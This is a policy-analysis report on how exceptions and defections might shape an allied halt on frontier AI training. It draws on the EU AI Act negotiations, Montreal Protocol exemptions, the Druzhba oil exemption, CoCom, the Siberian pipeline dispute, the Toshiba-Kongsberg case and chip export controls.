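A member could win an exception by persuading the others to write or interpret the rules so that they don't cover its company's work. Western governments bargained in this way for decades in CoCom, the Cold War committee that restricted exports to the communist bloc and had its own procedure for exceptions. For an AI halt, we can only infer which members would seek which exceptions, based on MIRI's draft treaty and each government's interests. Rules on AI, a pesticide and Russian oil give firmer evidence of how exceptions develop once governments grant them.

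### Where the rules could bend

France would probably try to raise the ceiling on training runs, since Mistral wants to train larger models than MIRI's draft allows. A higher ceiling would help Mistral without naming it, so it would look less like a favour. Scher and colleagues also call the draft's ceiling a guess, which would make it hard to defend in a negotiation. If better methods keep cutting compute needs to a third each year, raising the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would use up about two years of whatever safety margin the lower ceiling provided.

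Britain and Germany might accept the ceiling but ask for a broad definition of narrow systems, Britain for scientific work such as DeepMind's and Germany for industrial AI. The draft would allow this, because the technical body can exempt any activity that its head considers safe. But a company can build a medical model by training a general one and then specialising it. Such a model might read X-rays well and also write malicious software, even if its maker called it narrow. Inspectors could not be sure whether it could write such software until they had tested the finished model.

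The United States has the strongest interest in improving existing models, because its companies own most of the best ones. If members relaxed the draft's separate limit on further training of such models, American companies could extend their lead while others started from weaker models. Even with the limit, some improvement would stay legal, because the draft does not count better prompts as training. Scher and colleagues warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test.

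The United States, Britain and France would all want to keep foreign inspectors away from military and intelligence computing. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that this could hurt the agreement if others think it unfair. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, goes further by excluding systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion applies whatever kind of organisation runs the system, so a private contractor's work can qualify. The Act also exempts research and development before a model's release, as the European Commission explains. That exemption may be sensible in a law about products, but a halt that copied it would forbid almost nothing, because a halt is meant to stop development.

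Any government whose companies had a training run under way or chips to deliver would ask for more time. Scher and colleagues considered replacing their 120-day deadline for declaring chip clusters with staged deadlines, starting with the largest clusters, but noted that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. A grace period for training would be riskier. Going by Fithian's estimate, six months could be long enough to finish one more model the size of GPT-6 Astra, and companies would hurry to start before the deadline.

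Countries that are behind, such as France, Germany, South Korea and the UAE, could ask for room to catch up. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals set a precedent by giving developing countries later deadlines than rich ones. A halt agreement might let each of them train one model up to the level of the best existing one, which would add less danger than a model that surpassed all others. However, every laboratory that learned to build such a model would be another place where a secret project could start.

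### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha got from the AI Act

Negotiations over the AI Act show how quickly a government can take up a national champion's cause. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on developers of general-purpose models, then often called foundation models. At a committee meeting on 9 November, officials from several member states opposed any such rules, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Ten days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported on a paper in which the three governments asked for codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

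They still wanted strict rules for high-risk applications built on the models. Meyer (2023) suggested in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the likely motive was to protect Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former minister close to Macron, led its lobbying. The company was only seven months old and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

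The three governments got only part of what they asked for. In December, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators kept binding duties for all general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of openly released models from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risks", which suits Mistral because it releases many models openly. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also test them, including by simulated attacks, and reduce any serious risks they find, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

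According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators dropped most of the binding obligations that Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. It also said that only GPT-4 was above the 10²⁵ threshold in early 2024. The group campaigns against corporate influence and has reason to stress how much the companies won. But Mensch himself called the final law "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder praised the late improvements.

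The 10²⁵ threshold gave both companies an exception without naming either. That exception should cover fewer companies as training runs grow, unless lawmakers raise the threshold. In a halt, a fixed compute ceiling would instead become looser over time, because better methods would allow more capable models to be trained under the same limit.

Lobbying continued after the law passed. In July 2025 Mistral's founders were among the signatories of an appeal to pause its enforcement, according to a report republished by BeBeez. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A government that failed to win an exception when a halt began could try again at each review.

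### How the pesticide exemption shrank

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop making and importing it by 1 January 2005, with exemptions that included one for "critical uses". Under this exemption, the treaty members' decision of November 2004, reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions*, let American companies produce or import 6,898 tonnes for 2006, which was 59 per cent of the total it permitted for 13 countries. Italy had the next-largest amount, 1,746 tonnes.

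American growers had to apply every year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed their applications, asked the treaty's members to approve the uses and then published a rule allowing production, as EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* describes. Even growers with an earlier approval had to resend their technical and economic evidence, according to a later EPA notice. When the United States submitted its request for 2015 in January 2013, only strawberries, fresh dates and dry-cured ham were left on the list.

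Methyl bromide use on American crops also fell, from about 60 million pounds in 1998 to 7.5 million pounds a year by 2013, according to North Carolina's environmental agency. Part of this fall came before the exemption began, as the treaty's earlier limits tightened. Stocks made before 2005 also softened the ban. EPA's *Methyl Bromide* puts them at 16,422 tonnes at the end of 2003 and 158 tonnes by the end of 2014. AI companies could prepare for a halt in the same way, by buying chips and training models before the deadline.

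The same treaty had a yearly exemption for essential uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that also damage the ozone layer. The exempted amount fell from 13,870 tonnes in 1996 to 908 tonnes in 2012, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*, though it rose between 2001 and 2004 and again in 2010.

### How the oil exemption became open-ended

In June 2022 the EU banned most imports of Russian crude oil but let Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic keep buying it through the Druzhba pipeline. The exemption was supposed to give the three landlocked countries time to find other suppliers, according to CREA's *The Last Mile*. The ban on seaborne crude took effect that December.

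The Czech Republic found another route by about spring 2025, but Hungary and Slovakia did not, and their exemption had no end date, according to RBC-Ukraine's *'Druzhba' bid*. The Russian share of Hungary's crude oil rose from 61 per cent before the invasion of Ukraine to 92 per cent in 2025, according to the Center for the Study of Democracy, a research institute cited in Euromaidan Press' *Why is the EU asking Ukraine to repair a pipeline* (2026). The institute called this a "permanent loophole". Hungary's oil company, MOL, acknowledged that a pipeline from Croatia could replace about 80 per cent of its supply.

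In late January 2026, damage to the Druzhba pipeline stopped deliveries. The European Commission let Hungary import Russian oil by sea through Croatia until the pipeline reopened, provided it reported the amounts every three months, according to Babel. Slovakia declared an oil emergency, and Hungary released 250,000 tonnes from its reserves, according to a Council of the EU document. Deliveries resumed on 23 April. Oil was still flowing in June, four years after the EU granted the exemption, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian oil exports to Hungary, Slovakia via Druzhba pipeline return to normal*. The EU has decided to end all purchases of Russian energy from 2027.

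The exemption also affected an EU loan to Ukraine. Hungary had been blocking the €90 billion loan, and it lifted its veto once Russian oil was flowing through the Druzhba pipeline again, according to Enerdata's *Russian oil transit resumes on Druzhba pipeline, Hungary lifts EUR90bn loan veto*. A member of a halt coalition could similarly use its vote to protect an exception for its national champion.

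### Why some exceptions shrink

| Exception | Early size | Later size | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, United States | 6,898 tonnes for 2006 | Three uses requested for 2015 | Every year, by the treaty's members |
| Essential uses of CFCs, all countries | 13,870 tonnes in 1996 | 908 tonnes in 2012 | Every year, by the treaty's members |
| Pipeline oil, Hungary | 61% of its crude came from Russia before the invasion | 92% in 2025 | Once, with no end date |

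The clearest difference is that American producers could not legally make methyl bromide for that use the following year without a new approval, so growers had to keep proving that they needed it. The oil exemption, by contrast, continued until the EU agreed to end it, which normally requires the consent of every member, including Hungary.

The ozone treaty's members also published how many tonnes of methyl bromide each country could have, so anyone could see whether the amounts were falling. A committee of specialists assessed each request, which made it harder for a government to claim that no substitute existed. Hungary's government, by contrast, could say that it had no good alternative, and the outside researchers who found that it did had no power over the exemption.

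However, review procedures don't fully explain why some exemptions end and others last. The Czech Republic had the same open-ended exemption as Hungary and still gave up Russian oil. Methyl bromide users could increasingly turn to substitutes, so being refused an exemption hurt them less each year. An AI exemption would probably become more valuable each year, because the company holding it could sell better models while its competitors could not improve theirs. It would therefore be harder to end than the methyl bromide exemption, even with the same review procedure.

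MIRI's draft has some of these safeguards, such as a technical body made up of specialists, but it sets no end date for exceptions and does not require the amount of compute they allow to be published. The United States could also veto a decision to withdraw an American company's exception. An allied coalition could do better by making every exception expire after a year and publishing how much compute each one allowed. Military exceptions would still be the hardest to control, because governments would not publish the amounts or let foreign specialists examine whether the exceptions were needed.

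### When a looser rule does more

The case for allowing exceptions resembles Barrett's case for "broad but shallow" treaties, since a strict rule with few members may delay dangerous AI for less time than a looser one that everyone follows. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the halt doesn't slow improvements in those methods. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that everyone obeyed would prevent such a model for about four years, and a ceiling of 10²⁵ for about two. MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months. Under these assumptions, a coalition should accept the looser ceiling if the stricter one would drive most countries away.

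If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the looser ceiling would not delay it, even if every country complied, while a strict American pause would still delay it by six months. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so a negotiator could easily agree to a rule that kept every country in the coalition without protecting any of them.

An allied halt would gain less from loosening its ceiling than a halt that included China, because China could catch up however strict the allies were. Exceptions might still be worth granting to keep a supplier that the other members cannot replace. If letting Mistral catch up persuaded France and the Netherlands to join, the coalition would gain control over ASML's machines, which could slow China as well. That would outweigh the risk from one more model at a level that American companies had already reached. An exception that let Mistral go beyond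 that level, or let American companies keep improving their best models, would be much harder to justify.

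## What happened when Cold War allies broke ranks on technology exports?

In 1982 European governments openly refused to obey an American embargo, and Washington lifted it within five months of extending it to their firms. In the same decade Japanese and Norwegian companies secretly broke the allies' shared export rules for years before their own governments punished them. Records of the US Congress, the CIA and the British Parliament cover much of both cases. Applying these cases to an AI halt requires inference, because the allies were restricting sales to the communist bloc and had not agreed to stop any work of their own.

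### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their restrictions through CoCom, a committee that began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and eleven European countries. No treaty created it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, the members may never have put their understanding in writing. They had no legal duty to obey CoCom's decisions, so decisions had to be unanimous.

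Members also kept the committee's work secret. West German officials thought a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because some governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. An AI halt could not be kept secret, because it would shut down well-known companies' projects.

CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which included civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They agreed not to sell some of these goods without permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It was down to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in March 1976.

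Each government wrote CoCom's rules into its own law and enforced them with its own customs officers and police, and some had far more staff than others. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that in the late 1980s the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 officials and Norway had six. CoCom had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

Members' representatives met weekly to consider exceptions, each allowing a firm to make one sale of a forbidden item. A single objection could block a request. The United States requested a large share of the exceptions, according to figures in the Office of Technology Assessment's report.

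| Year | All requests | American requests | American share | Refused | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 41% | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 44% | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 43% | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 39% | 31 | 0 |

The United States asked CoCom for exceptions more often than any other member, probably because it led the world in computers, which CoCom restricted heavily. Yet it had a reputation as the strictest member and objected most often to other members' requests. In 1977, it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused.

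CoCom's rules called for a decision on each exception request within 18 days, and the United States missed that deadline more often than any other member. Some foreign officials suspected that it was delaying their firms' sales to help American ones. Slow bureaucracy is at least as likely an explanation, since several American departments had to review each request and some of their officials did not know about the deadline. A halt coalition would face the same suspicion if the United States could both seek exceptions and veto other members' requests.

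Governments could also bypass the committee. They could declare a sale to be in the national interest and go ahead despite a refusal, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they never told CoCom about a difficult sale. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then relented because a French company was already selling similar machines. Wrubel reports that CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to those sales. The Soviet Union already had French presses, so the refusal mainly hurt Cyril Bath.

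The United States once had more leverage over its allies. In 1949 its aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with the East was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the communist bloc, unless he found that doing so would harm American security. No president ever cut off aid under the act. When CoCom granted an ally an exception, the president had grounds to continue its aid, which helped both sides avoid a confrontation.

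CoCom survived this loss of leverage because members had their own uses for it. French critics of the committee still valued it for slowing technology transfer, and Japan could cite CoCom's list of controlled exports when China or the Soviet Union pressed for sensitive goods. A government in a halt coalition might likewise cite the agreement when a powerful national company demanded permission to train a larger model.

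### The Siberian pipeline

The members showed less restraint when Washington restricted exports beyond the agreed list. In July 1978, for example, President Carter blocked the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, and a French firm won the contract. Three years later the same problem arose over a far larger project.

In 1979 the Soviet Union began negotiating to build a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. It would supply nearly 30 billion cubic metres a year for 25 years to West Germany, France, Italy, Austria and others. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* called it the largest East-West trade project so far. West German and French utilities signed contracts for the gas in late 1981, and Austria followed in June 1982. European firms would supply much of the equipment, including compressors to push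 the gas along.

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and, from 30 December, banned American sales to it of equipment for moving and refining oil and gas. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), this stopped General Electric from shipping the rotors that European firms needed for compressors on a Soviet gas pipeline. France and West Germany said they would go on supplying equipment for the pipeline.

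The Europeans could still get around the ban, because the French company Alsthom could make the rotors under a General Electric licence. In February 1982, officials in Washington considered closing this route. The State Department opposed doing so, at least for the time being, partly because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures (CIA, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions*, 1982).

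In June Reagan extended the ban anyway to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. A firm in Glasgow or Paris now had to obey an American order that its own government had rejected, and break contracts it had already signed. Several of these firms badly needed the work. AEG-Telefunken in West Germany might go bankrupt without a $265 million contract held by its subsidiary, according to a second brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982).

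The governments told their firms to deliver. France ordered its firms to defy the ban, and Italy made clear that it expected the same. On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law that let ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade measures. According to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament, he applied it to four firms that had signed their contracts before the ban. He called the American action "repugnant in international law" but said he had limited his own response to avoid escalating the dispute. Ten days later the European Community (1982) formally asked Washington to withdraw the measures.

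In late August a Soviet freighter left France with compressors made by the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries. Washington barred the subsidiary and the French firm Creusot-Loire from buying any American goods or services. On 9 September another freighter left Glasgow with six turbines made by John Brown Engineering, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982). Two members of Reagan's cabinet wanted to bar John Brown only from oil and gas technology, because a full ban might destroy a good ally's firm. The Commerce Department eventually issued orders against firms in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain, as the title of *International Trade Administration, Department of Commerce Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries* (1982) indicates.

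By October the penalties were hurting companies in four allied countries, and the turbines were already at sea or in Soviet hands. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, met his NATO counterparts in Canada, where they agreed that they needed to settle the dispute quickly and prevent another, according to Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982). Reagan lifted the sanctions in mid-November and presented this as part of an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet Union, though France said it was not a party to any agreement.

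The understanding did not end the quarrel. Two years later, *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports* (Drozdiak, 1984) reported that West Germany and other allies were warning the United States against any further restrictions on trade with the East.

### Was the complaint about grain fair?

The Europeans' most damaging argument was that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended an earlier grain embargo under heavy pressure from American farmers. Cockfield told the House of Lords that it was "quite inequitable" to ship large quantities of grain while expecting allies to bear most of the burden of the sanctions. Other peers said that 3,000 British jobs were at risk, and that almost 20 per cent of people were already out of work in Clydebank, where John Brown was an employer.

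Supporters of the sanctions could answer that the two kinds of trade had different effects. The Soviet Union had to spend foreign currency on grain, which its people ate, while the pipeline would earn foreign currency for 25 years and give Moscow some power over Europe's heating. In August 1982 the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* praised Reagan's toughness and warned that Europe could become dependent on Soviet energy. Cockfield answered that worry by saying Siberian gas would not make up a major part of Western Europe's supplies. The United States had also accepted some losses, since its own companies could not complete their pipeline sales either.

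The American distinction between grain and pipeline equipment makes sense if the aim was to weaken the Soviet economy over the long run. But Reagan imposed the sanctions in response to martial law in Poland, and a grain embargo would have punished that at least as well as a pipeline embargo. The choice protected grain farmers in Iowa at the expense of pipeline suppliers in Clydebank. According to the online magazine Riddle, European governments also saw no clear evidence that Moscow was behind the Polish crackdown. Riddle argues that American reluctance to share the cost of the sanctions damaged Washington's credibility.

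An AI halt could easily produce a similar quarrel if it stopped Korea's exports of high-bandwidth memory but let American companies continue selling access to their existing models. Washington would have a sound safety reason for the difference, but the Korean government would find it easier to accept if American companies were also giving up something they could easily have kept.

Britain protected only contracts that its firms had signed before Reagan's ban, which suggests that a ban limited to future orders would have met less resistance. An immediate halt to frontier AI would also interfere with existing contracts, including SK hynix's long-term agreements to supply memory.

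### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

While governments argued over the pipeline, several firms were preparing a sale that none of those governments would have defended. John Walker, an American who spied for Moscow, had given the Soviets information showing that the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise. Soviet buyers then looked in the West for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

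In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary about half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, agreed to supply propeller-design software and the computers that would guide the machines. The companies signed five contracts in 1981, according to Wrubel.

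Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million, and they went to a shipyard along with computers from Kongsberg. Each machine could shape a propeller 30 feet across. CoCom forbade the export of machines that could move along three or more axes at once, and these could move along nine. Toshiba Machine therefore told Japan's trade ministry, known as MITI, that it was selling a simpler two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for the simpler machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

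No Japanese official noticed that the machines differed from the ones on the permit. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four more machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million, and passed them off as drilling machines. Wrubel notes that Japanese newspapers later claimed that an official at MITI, the ministry that was supposed to catch such violations, had written a memo explaining how to avoid the CoCom rules.

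Kazuo Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office and had helped install the machines in Leningrad, exposed the sale. He resigned in 1985, after the firm refused to promote him, and wrote to CoCom in Paris that December with details of the exports. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money for his silence. Whatever his motives, the facts in his letter were largely correct. Pentagon officials said they had worked out the truth from a series of clues, without any letter. King's College London suggests that more than one thing may have brought the sale to light.

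CoCom had no investigators of its own, so it asked Japan to look into the allegation. The companies denied it, and the Japanese government did little for more than a year. In early 1987 the United States pressed both Japan and Norway, and Norway's investigation helped expose the Japanese side. A Detroit newspaper published the story that April, six years after the first contract. By then Japan's time limit for prosecuting the original exports had run out.

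Toshiba then hired an American law firm to investigate its subsidiary. The lawyers found that people at the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, their report also described burned records and employees whose warnings the company had stifled. Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known.

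Japan punished the firms within weeks of the publicity. It banned Toshiba Machine from exporting anything to communist countries for a year and C. Itoh from selling them machine tools for three months, while Wako Koeki received only a written reprimand. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, although nobody had shown that they were involved. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave two Toshiba Machine executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year, and fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the price of the first four machines.

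The export ban cost Toshiba Machine an estimated $100 million in lost sales, much more than the fine or the $28.1 million it had earned from the eight machines. If its profit margins were similar on both sets of sales, cheating was worthwhile as long as it thought the chance of discovery was below about 28 per cent. Japan then raised the maximum length of such bans from one year to three, which on the same figures would lower the threshold to about 9 per cent. This calculation leaves out the damage to Toshiba's reputation, which may have been the largest loss and which the executives who approved the sale probably did not foresee.

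Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and reviewed the firm's export licences back to 1970. It also proposed more licensing staff and a law giving prosecutors ten years to act instead of two. Japan promised to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80 and to contribute more money to CoCom. It also gave MITI new powers to restrict exports for reasons of international security, according to the National Academies.

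The US Congress wanted harsher penalties. Members smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted for an amendment by Jake Garn that would have banned imports from both groups, including the parent companies, for two to five years. The Reagan administration argued that this would make allies reluctant to cooperate through CoCom. Apple, IBM and other American companies also lobbied against it, and Apple pointed out that Toshiba was the only supplier of one of its printers. The trade law that Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from the two subsidiaries for three years, but only barred the parent companies from selling to the federal government during that time.

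### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Congress was angry because the machines might have made Soviet submarines harder to hear. One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had given the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms said the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10, which would be a drop of 95 per cent, while Representative Duncan Hunter put the drop at 50 per cent. King's College London collected estimates of the cost ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

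The larger claims about the Toshiba machines do not fit the dates well. The shipyard had installed only two of them by the end of 1983, so they cannot explain why a submarine was already quiet before 1984. *The Third Battle*, a study by the historian Owen Cote for the US Naval War College, places Soviet "acoustic parity" with the United States in a period that began in 1980. According to The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III*, some sailors nicknamed an earlier class, the Victor III, the "Walker submarines" because they thought Walker's spying explained why it was quieter than its predecessors.

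American officials first thought that the Soviet Union was using the nine-axis machines for submarine propellers. They later concluded that those were for aircraft carriers and that the five-axis machines cut the submarine propellers, as Wrubel records. The shipyard did not have the five-axis machines running until late 1984, about two and a half years before the scandal broke. That left little time to build new propellers, fit them to a large part of the fleet and measure the difference.

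Propellers were only one source of noise. Soviet builders also made engine parts more precisely and covered hulls with material that absorbs sonar. Other Western firms had also sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold it 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, some of which helped to make submarine propellers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviet Union already had French submarine equipment. Toshiba obviously wanted to share the blame, but the Norwegian findings make its claim more believable.

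The machines probably did help the Soviet navy, which paid $28 million and went to great trouble to get them. They may well have made propellers quicker to produce or better finished after 1984. But they cannot explain the quieting that came earlier, and the Pentagon had no good way to separate their effect from that of Walker's information, the French equipment and Soviet engineers' own work. A halt coalition would have the same difficulty judging a breach. If a member with a secret project later released a much better model, its partners could not easily tell how much of the improvement came from banned training and how much from legal work on prompts or narrow systems.

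### Open refusal and secret breach

| | Siberian pipeline | Toshiba–Kongsberg |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke ranks | Governments in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany | Companies in Japan and Norway |
| Which rule | An American ban that the allies had never accepted | A CoCom rule that both governments had accepted |
| How long it stayed hidden | It was public from the start | About three years from the first shipment to Kumagai's letter, and another 16 months until the press reported it |
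| Who punished the firms | The United States | Japan and Norway, and later the United States |
| What ended the dispute | The United States lifted its ban | The two governments punished the firms and tightened their laws |

The pipeline dispute was bitter but short. Each side knew what the other was doing, and the allied governments had made their position public, so backing down would have embarrassed them. Washington could punish allied firms only by harming customers and suppliers that it needed. The dispute was settled mostly by the United States giving way.

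The allied governments had no position to defend in the Toshiba case. Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, accused Toshiba Machine of betraying the country, and his government could punish the firm, apologise and strengthen its laws without giving up any principle. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* reports that when the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, visited Tokyo, he and Nakasone also agreed to strengthen defences against submarines. Japan was thereby offering to help make up for the damage, whatever its size.

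This repair worked only after the breach became public. The scandal led allied governments to investigate their own companies, and they found more offences, according to Bown (2023), who concludes that few NATO members had been enforcing their laws properly. Wrubel says that before the scandal, Washington had overlooked its allies' evasions for fear that pressure would break up CoCom. The United States had at least known where it stood when allies refused openly, but overlooking their evasions had let it believe that the embargo was tighter than it was.

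### How a halt would differ

CoCom asked its members to keep certain goods from an enemy but left them free to make, use and improve those goods. Trade with the East was only 2 to 6 per cent of the larger West European countries' total trade in the early 1980s. A halt to frontier AI would forbid members to do some of the development themselves, whoever the customer was. If it also stopped production of AI chips, it could cost TSMC much of its revenue. Governments that defied Washington over a few turbine contracts would have a much stronger motive to defy it over their main industries.

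Commercial self-interest sometimes discouraged companies from breaking CoCom's rules, but it would not discourage them from training models during a halt. French and West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies were wary of selling their newest technology to the Soviet Union, which might become a competitor, and that firms watched one another for illegal sales. In a halt, companies would have just as much reason to report a rival that kept training, but each would also want to build the next model itself.

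A government that cheated on a halt could not repair the damage as Japan did. Nakasone could punish Toshiba Machine because it had deceived most or all of his officials. If a government were running the secret project itself, in a military data centre for instance, it would have no one else to blame and a strong reason to obstruct an inquiry. There was a hint of this problem in Norway, where the state owned Kongsberg and investigators were reluctant to look closely at what its management had known.

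A secret training run might also leave less of a trail than the Toshiba sale did. That sale involved a foreign buyer, five contracts, export papers in two countries, several shiploads of heavy machinery and repeated visits to Leningrad by engineers, yet it took years to come out. A member's own laboratory could train a model without a foreign customer or a customs form. It would need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for, and staff, any of whom might report it, as Kumagai did.

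## How have allies behaved under US-led chip export controls?

The Netherlands and Japan have adopted many of the American restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China, but months or years after Washington did, and they kept some of the trade that Washington wanted to stop. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would make them match the remaining restrictions. These controls are the closest modern guide to how allies might share the burden of a halt. But like CoCom's rules, they require companies to give up only a customer, not a whole line of work. The evidence is two American bills, company figures, and official and press statements, and any conclusion about a halt is an inference.

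### How the Netherlands and Japan came to follow

In 2019 the Dutch company ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to China. American law covered a foreign product only if American parts made up enough of its value, and this machine fell below the threshold. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, therefore raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that opposes the act. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

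On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department, acting without allies, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories to make them. Applied Materials and other American toolmakers lost sales that the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could still make, so the United States spent the winter pressing the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines on 1 September, but let the company use licences it already held until the end of the year.

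Japan's chip export controls took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. MIRI thinks an American pause could last about six months, so allies that took as long to join a halt would join after it had ended.

In October 2023 Washington went further than the Dutch list by requiring an American licence to ship two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch added both machines to their own list in September 2024, and ASML told shareholders that it would now apply for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. Amuse on X counts this as proof that patient pressure works. The Dutch government could also say that it had regained control of its own exports, though it did so by adopting the American restriction.

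### What the allied rules left out

American rules restrict sales of some tools to all of China and of nearly everything to particular factories. The Dutch and Japanese rules depend mainly on lists of tools, so Dutch and Japanese companies can sell an unlisted machine to a factory that American companies may not supply. FDD Action, a Washington campaign group, calls this the "allied gap" in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

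The gap has helped China to make AI chips. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese firms can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

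Allies and Americans also disagree about servicing machines that China already owns. Lithography machines need repairs, spare parts and software updates, and ASML earns between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year from this work in China. Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to hurt Chinese production. Critics reply that Chinese companies would take the machines apart, hire ASML's local staff and learn to maintain or copy them. Both could be right, since production could fall at first and Chinese engineers could become more capable later.

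### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States can claim authority over a foreign product because of what it contains or how it was made. The first Trump administration used the second method, the foreign direct product rule, against Huawei in 2020. The rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

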